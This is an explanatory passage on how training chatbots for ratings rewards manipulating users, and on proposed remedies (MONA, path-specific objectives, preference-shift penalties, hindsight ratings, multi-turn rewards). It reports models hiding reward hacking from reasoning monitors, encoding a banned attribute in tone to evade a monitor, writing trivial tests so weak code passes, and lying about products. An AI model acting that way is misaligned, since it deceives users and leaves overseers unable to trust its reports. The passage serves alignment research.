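Many of these corrections depend on a person or system recognising misconduct, so a policy can escape a penalty by making its misconduct harder to recognise. For example, when Williams and colleagues used a judge to remove harmful conversations from training, the booking assistant switched from falsely confirming bookings to discouraging users from booking.

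Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

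If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, and hacks it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Open hacking therefore fell by about 10%, much less than the 61% drop in vocabulary suggests.

This was a small run that was not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though it may not have caused the extra hacking.

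A penalty on flattery could fail in the same way, although the shortcuts in Google's run did not involve flattery. If a company penalises phrases such as "what a brilliant idea", the policy can keep the user's approval by leaving out the reasons the idea won't work. Penalising the omission would be safer, but it requires a judge who knows what the reply should have included. The company also needs a second detector that it never uses in training, so that it can tell whether sycophancy has fallen or only become harder to see. If it uses that detector's scores to choose which of ten candidate versions to release, the detector becomes a training signal too.

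## Can training remove the incentive to influence users?

Penalties and limits work only on harm that somebody detects. Some researchers have instead proposed changing which effects of a reply count towards its reward, or when raters score it. If changing the user doesn't increase the policy's reward, training won't reinforce that behavior, even when no judge would notice it.

### How far ahead should the reward look?

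The horizon is the number of messages whose ratings count towards a reply. In the quarrel over a loan, counting only the first rating favoured good advice, while counting later ratings favoured the advice that isolated the man. A short horizon was safer in that case, but it also ignores harm that lowers ratings later. Suppose a chatbot praises a woman's plan to sell cakes for less than the ingredients cost. She rates the praise 0.3 points higher than she would have rated a warning, but once she starts losing money, she rates each later message 0.1 points lower than she otherwise would.

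If a bad reply changes the first rating by *a* and each later rating by *b*, its advantage over a good reply across *H* messages is

$$a+(H-1)\,b$$

| Messages counted | Praising the cake plan | Isolating the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 10 | −0.6 | +2.6 |

Training favours a bad reply when its number is positive. With a horizon of one message, training favours the praise. With a horizon of two or three, it favours both the praise and the isolating advice, and with five or more, only the isolating advice. Training therefore favours at least one of the bad replies at every horizon.

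*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes three effects of a longer horizon. A policy can learn forms of influence that take several steps, and influence that lowers reward at first has more time to make up for it. But delayed harms also start to count. For example, clickbait gets clicks at first but reduces readers' trust later, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

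They also analyze a simple case in which a user can change once and never change back. They prove that if the changed user gives a higher average reward than the unchanged user ever could, the best policy over a long enough horizon always brings about the change. Shortening the horizon avoids this result, but Williams and colleagues still found harmful policies in conversations with only one or two replies.

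### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the horizon short and getting the foresight from an overseer. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training works as follows:

1. The policy takes one step, such as sending a reply.
2. The overseer estimates how much that step will help with the rest of the task, without observing what happens next.
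3. Training adds this estimate to any immediate reward and adjusts the policy using only that sum.
4. The policy takes its next step, and nothing that happens there changes the score of the earlier one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores step *i* by its own reward and all later rewards, while MONA uses only two terms from the step itself:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

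Here γ is a discount on later rewards, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. In the quarrel example, the man's rating of 0.9 on the second day would add nothing to the score of the first day's advice. But an overseer who expected a phone call to help would still give that advice a high score.

The method targets tricks that need at least two steps. None of the three settings used to test it involved a conversation with a user.

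In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The pattern held across ten training runs per method.

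In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained in the ordinary way kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using the applicant's nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it stressed how little money the applicant had left. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality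 didn't affect its decisions.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box in the hole, so an agent could earn two points by first blocking the camera with one of the boxes. Agents trained with a longer horizon learned to do this, but those trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. A developer with a poor overseer therefore has more reason to use the longer-horizon training that MONA is meant to avoid.

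The protection can easily fail. In another loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The policy again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, because the tone influenced the frozen copy. For the protection to work, approval has to depend on whether a step looks useful in advance rather than on its outcome.

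MONA's biggest limitation for chatbots, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't stop a policy from preferring an agreeable falsehood in a single reply. It also leaves an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. If the man in the quarrel gives it, the policy still gains by flattering him today, though not by influencing how he rates it tomorrow. An independent overseer would help with both problems, but someone would have to judge each reply or train a model to do so.

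The method can also make a chatbot miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. A chatbot might ask an odd question that would prove useful three turns later, but the overseer approves the question only if its purpose is clear. In early 2025, the researchers thought this loss wasn't justified for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

### Counting the help but not the change in the user

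A reply can raise later ratings by two routes:

- reply → progress on the user's problem → rating
- reply → change in the user's beliefs or wishes → rating

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training only on the first route. They call the user's beliefs and wishes a "delicate" part of the world, meaning that it is hard to say which values deserve a reward and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. To score a reply *a*, a developer calculates

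$$U\big(a,\;Z_{\bar a}\big)$$

where *U* is the total reward and *Z* with the subscript *ā* is the user's state as it would have been after some default reply *ā*. The reply's effect on the user's problem counts, but its effect on the user doesn't.

If the default advice in the quarrel is to ring his sister, the man would be calm on the second day and rate the sympathetic message 0.6. That second-day rating now counts for both kinds of advice, so the good advice scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the bad advice scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. This removes the bad advice's advantage without anyone having to decide whether isolation is bad.

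The method is hard to apply because nobody observes the man both isolated and calm. With more than one step, the developer generally can't determine the quantity the method needs from experiments alone and has to rely on a simulation or extra assumptions. The paper suggests three approximations: simulating a trusted default policy, forecasting how the user's state would normally develop, or holding that state at its starting value.

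The researchers tried all three in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. None stopped the drift, because even random recommendations change readers somewhat in this simulation. The method removes a reason to influence people, but the system can still influence them by accident, so it is safe only if the user's state is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence seldom does harm. A person in a mental health crisis is probably not stable in this sense.

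The method also allows a policy to exploit a weakness it did not cause. In the paper's smallest example, an agent can reach an ice cream quickly only by pushing someone off a path into a river. An agent trained with this method takes the long way round, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a policy could earn high ratings from the gameable therapy users without changing their wishes, so this method would not have removed the reward for encouraging them.

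Helping a user in conversation often means changing the user, a problem that news recommendation mostly avoids. A tutor, for example, helps a student by correcting a mistaken belief about fractions. A developer who treats all beliefs as delicate would give the tutor no credit for this. The developer could exempt beliefs about mathematics, but would then have to decide which other subjects to exempt.

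### A penalty on shifting preferences

A related method allows influence but makes some of it costly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on past clicks to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then choose some "safe" preferences for comparison. One set is the preferences users started with. The other is the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which stands in for life without the system. The recommender maximises

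$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u^{\text{rnd}}_t)\big]$$

The three terms measure how engaging the chosen content is under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count. Content that appeals to users only after the system has changed their preferences therefore scores poorly.

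They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences were known. The figures are totals over a session.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon, no penalty** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| **Long horizon, no penalty** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| **Short horizon, with penalty** | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
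| **Long horizon, with penalty** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement by changing users' preferences so that they liked its content. Judged by their original preferences, that content was worth roughly nothing. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company might disagree. Even the short-horizon recommender without a penalty changed users' preferences, though by less.

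The penalty also worked when the recommender was trained on predicted users. For the unpenalised recommender trained this way, the prediction model estimated the sum of the three scores at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. But it still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it would have been good enough to choose between the two.

A chat company would find the comparison harder to define. Random replies can't stand in for having no chatbot the way a random list of videos can roughly stand in for having no recommender. The company could follow similar people who don't use the product, but that would give an average for a group, and the penalty needs an estimate of what each user would have come to want without the chatbot.

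### Rating a reply after its consequences

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the rater judges the chatbot only after learning how its advice turned out. After the conversation, a real or simulated user makes a decision, and a language model simulates the result. If the simulation leaves out the conversation, a false promise about a product can't make the simulated product better.

The main test was a shopping assistant. The assistant had a table of three products and their features. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products. The outcome scored 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and up to 1 if it was suitable, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for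 training.

When the ratings came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the ratings came after the simulated result, both satisfaction and true value rose.

Then 200 people shopped with assistants based on Llama-3-8B. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

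| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before learning the result** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after learning the result** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True value of the decision** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate, based on returns** | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a company that collects thumbs-up ratings. People liked the two assistants almost equally when the conversation ended, so a trial based on those ratings would have missed the difference between helping customers and misleading them. But the participants only evaluated the finished assistants. They chose among a few fixed questions, read prewritten replies and spent none of their own money.

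*MONA* objects that hindsight feedback makes approval depend on outcomes, which brought back the hidden nationality signals in its loan experiment. It favors keeping foresight feedback and finding other remedies for single-reply sycophancy. The objection seems strongest for tasks with many steps, where a policy can affect how the outcome comes about. When a policy lies about a television, only hindsight gives the rater the missing fact.

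Even in shopping, the chatbot influences what the customer decides. In the human study, only people who bought the product learned whether it suited them. If training worked the same way, an assistant could talk someone out of a good purchase without lowering its rating. There was a similar gap in the feedback for the booking assistant that discouraged a user from going to a film festival.

Hindsight is also less useful when the advice changes what the rater wants. A month after cutting off his sister, the man in the quarrel might learn exactly what happened and still be glad he did it.

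### Rewarding where the conversation leads

Unlike MONA, multi-turn rewards deliberately give a reply credit for what the user does next. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate reply by simulating three possible continuations of up to two further turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The score combines task success with a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

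A two-turn reward can correct the bias against clarifying questions. In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a reply with complete code, although the code wrongly removed common words. The two-turn reward scored a reply higher if it first asked what the user needed, because that led to correct code.

The training raised a small model's accuracy on difficult maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%, while telling the original model to ask more questions raised it to 12.5%. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and people finished 10.4% sooner. One participant complained that the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", so training the assistant to look ahead may have reduced this kind of passive agreement.

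On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%. But it answered directly in only 72% of clear cases, down from 90%, so many of its new requests for clarification were unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues' experiments did not test whether the assistant changed what people believed or wanted. Their reward gives some protection, because the task score compares the result with a reference answer fixed before the conversation, so talking the simulated user into an easier task doesn't improve the score. But advice on a family quarrel has no reference answer. If a developer replaced the task score with the simulated user's satisfaction at the end, the same two-turn reward would favour telling the man to cut off his sister.

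### Which version of the user should count?

All these methods need a standard for judging a reply when the user's wishes may change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that no standard they examined works in every case. They represent a person as a set of possible states, each with its own reward function, and let the AI's actions move the person between states. The developer must then choose which state's judgement counts at each moment.

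In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, he gives a recommender 10 points for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him a theory. After a single exposure he becomes a believer, and from then on he gives 100 points for being shown a theory and −100 for being left alone. Over two steps, converting him earns a total of 0 points, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30.

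In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. She gives a digital personal trainer 10 points for leaving her alone and −100 for nudging her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she gives 100 points for nudges and −100 for being left alone. Many people would want the recommender to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. But the numbers in the two examples are identical, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana the same way.

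The paper compares eight standards. To test them on a harder case, suppose a woman asks a chatbot on Monday to help her quit smoking and not to give in if she asks for an excuse. On Thursday evening she has a craving and asks it to tell her that one cigarette won't matter. Without the chatbot, she would soon have given up trying to quit. The chatbot could support her, reassure her that smoking is fine, or do nothing.

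| Standard | Whose judgement counts | What it implies for the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | Her view at each moment, added up | Reassure her, if a contented smoker gives higher ratings than someone struggling to quit |
| **Final** | Her view at the end | Make her a happy non-smoker or a happy smoker, whichever scores higher |
| **Initial** | Her view on Monday | Keep supporting her, even if she later changes her mind after careful thought |
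| **Natural shifts** | The views she would have had without the chatbot | Stop supporting her, since she would have given up |
| **Constrained real-time** | Her view at each moment, with no change to how her wishes would have developed | Don't strengthen her resolve |
| **Myopic** | Her view now, ignoring the future | Supply the excuse on Thursday |
| **Privileged** | One state that the developer selects | Support her, if the developer selects the state in which she wants to quit |
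| **Unambiguously desirable** | Every state she could reach | Do only what all of them prefer to doing nothing |

The last standard is the paper's own proposal. Formally, it allows a policy π only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable state }\theta$$

where *EU* is the expected total reward as judged in state θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that no other beats in some state without doing worse in another. This rules out reassuring her that smoking is fine, because on Monday she would object. But if she resents every reminder during a craving, it may also rule out helping her quit.

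Several proposed remedies resemble standards in the table. The paper links both the path-specific objective and the earlier penalty on preference shifts to the natural-shifts standard, which excludes helping people improve more than they would have alone. Hindsight ratings come closest to the final standard, which does not limit how a chatbot brings about the view it is judged by.

Each of the eight standards fails in at least one simple case, but this doesn't prove that every possible standard must. The argument also relies on adding up and comparing scores from different versions of the same person, which philosophers dispute. Doing nothing is hard to define for a chatbot, since ignoring someone's message also affects them. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends through changes of mind without a complete theory of which version of the friend's wishes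 should count.

The smoker also told the chatbot in advance how she wanted it to influence her, which her ratings leave out. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't directly express a person's wish about how their own wishes should change, and suggest adding this. A developer could treat Monday's request as permission for one kind of influence. The chatbot could remind her on Thursday of the reasons she gave, without frightening her or making up facts, and she could cancel the arrangement with a day's notice. The developer would still have to decide whether a day is long enough for a craving to pass and short enough to respect a real change of mind.
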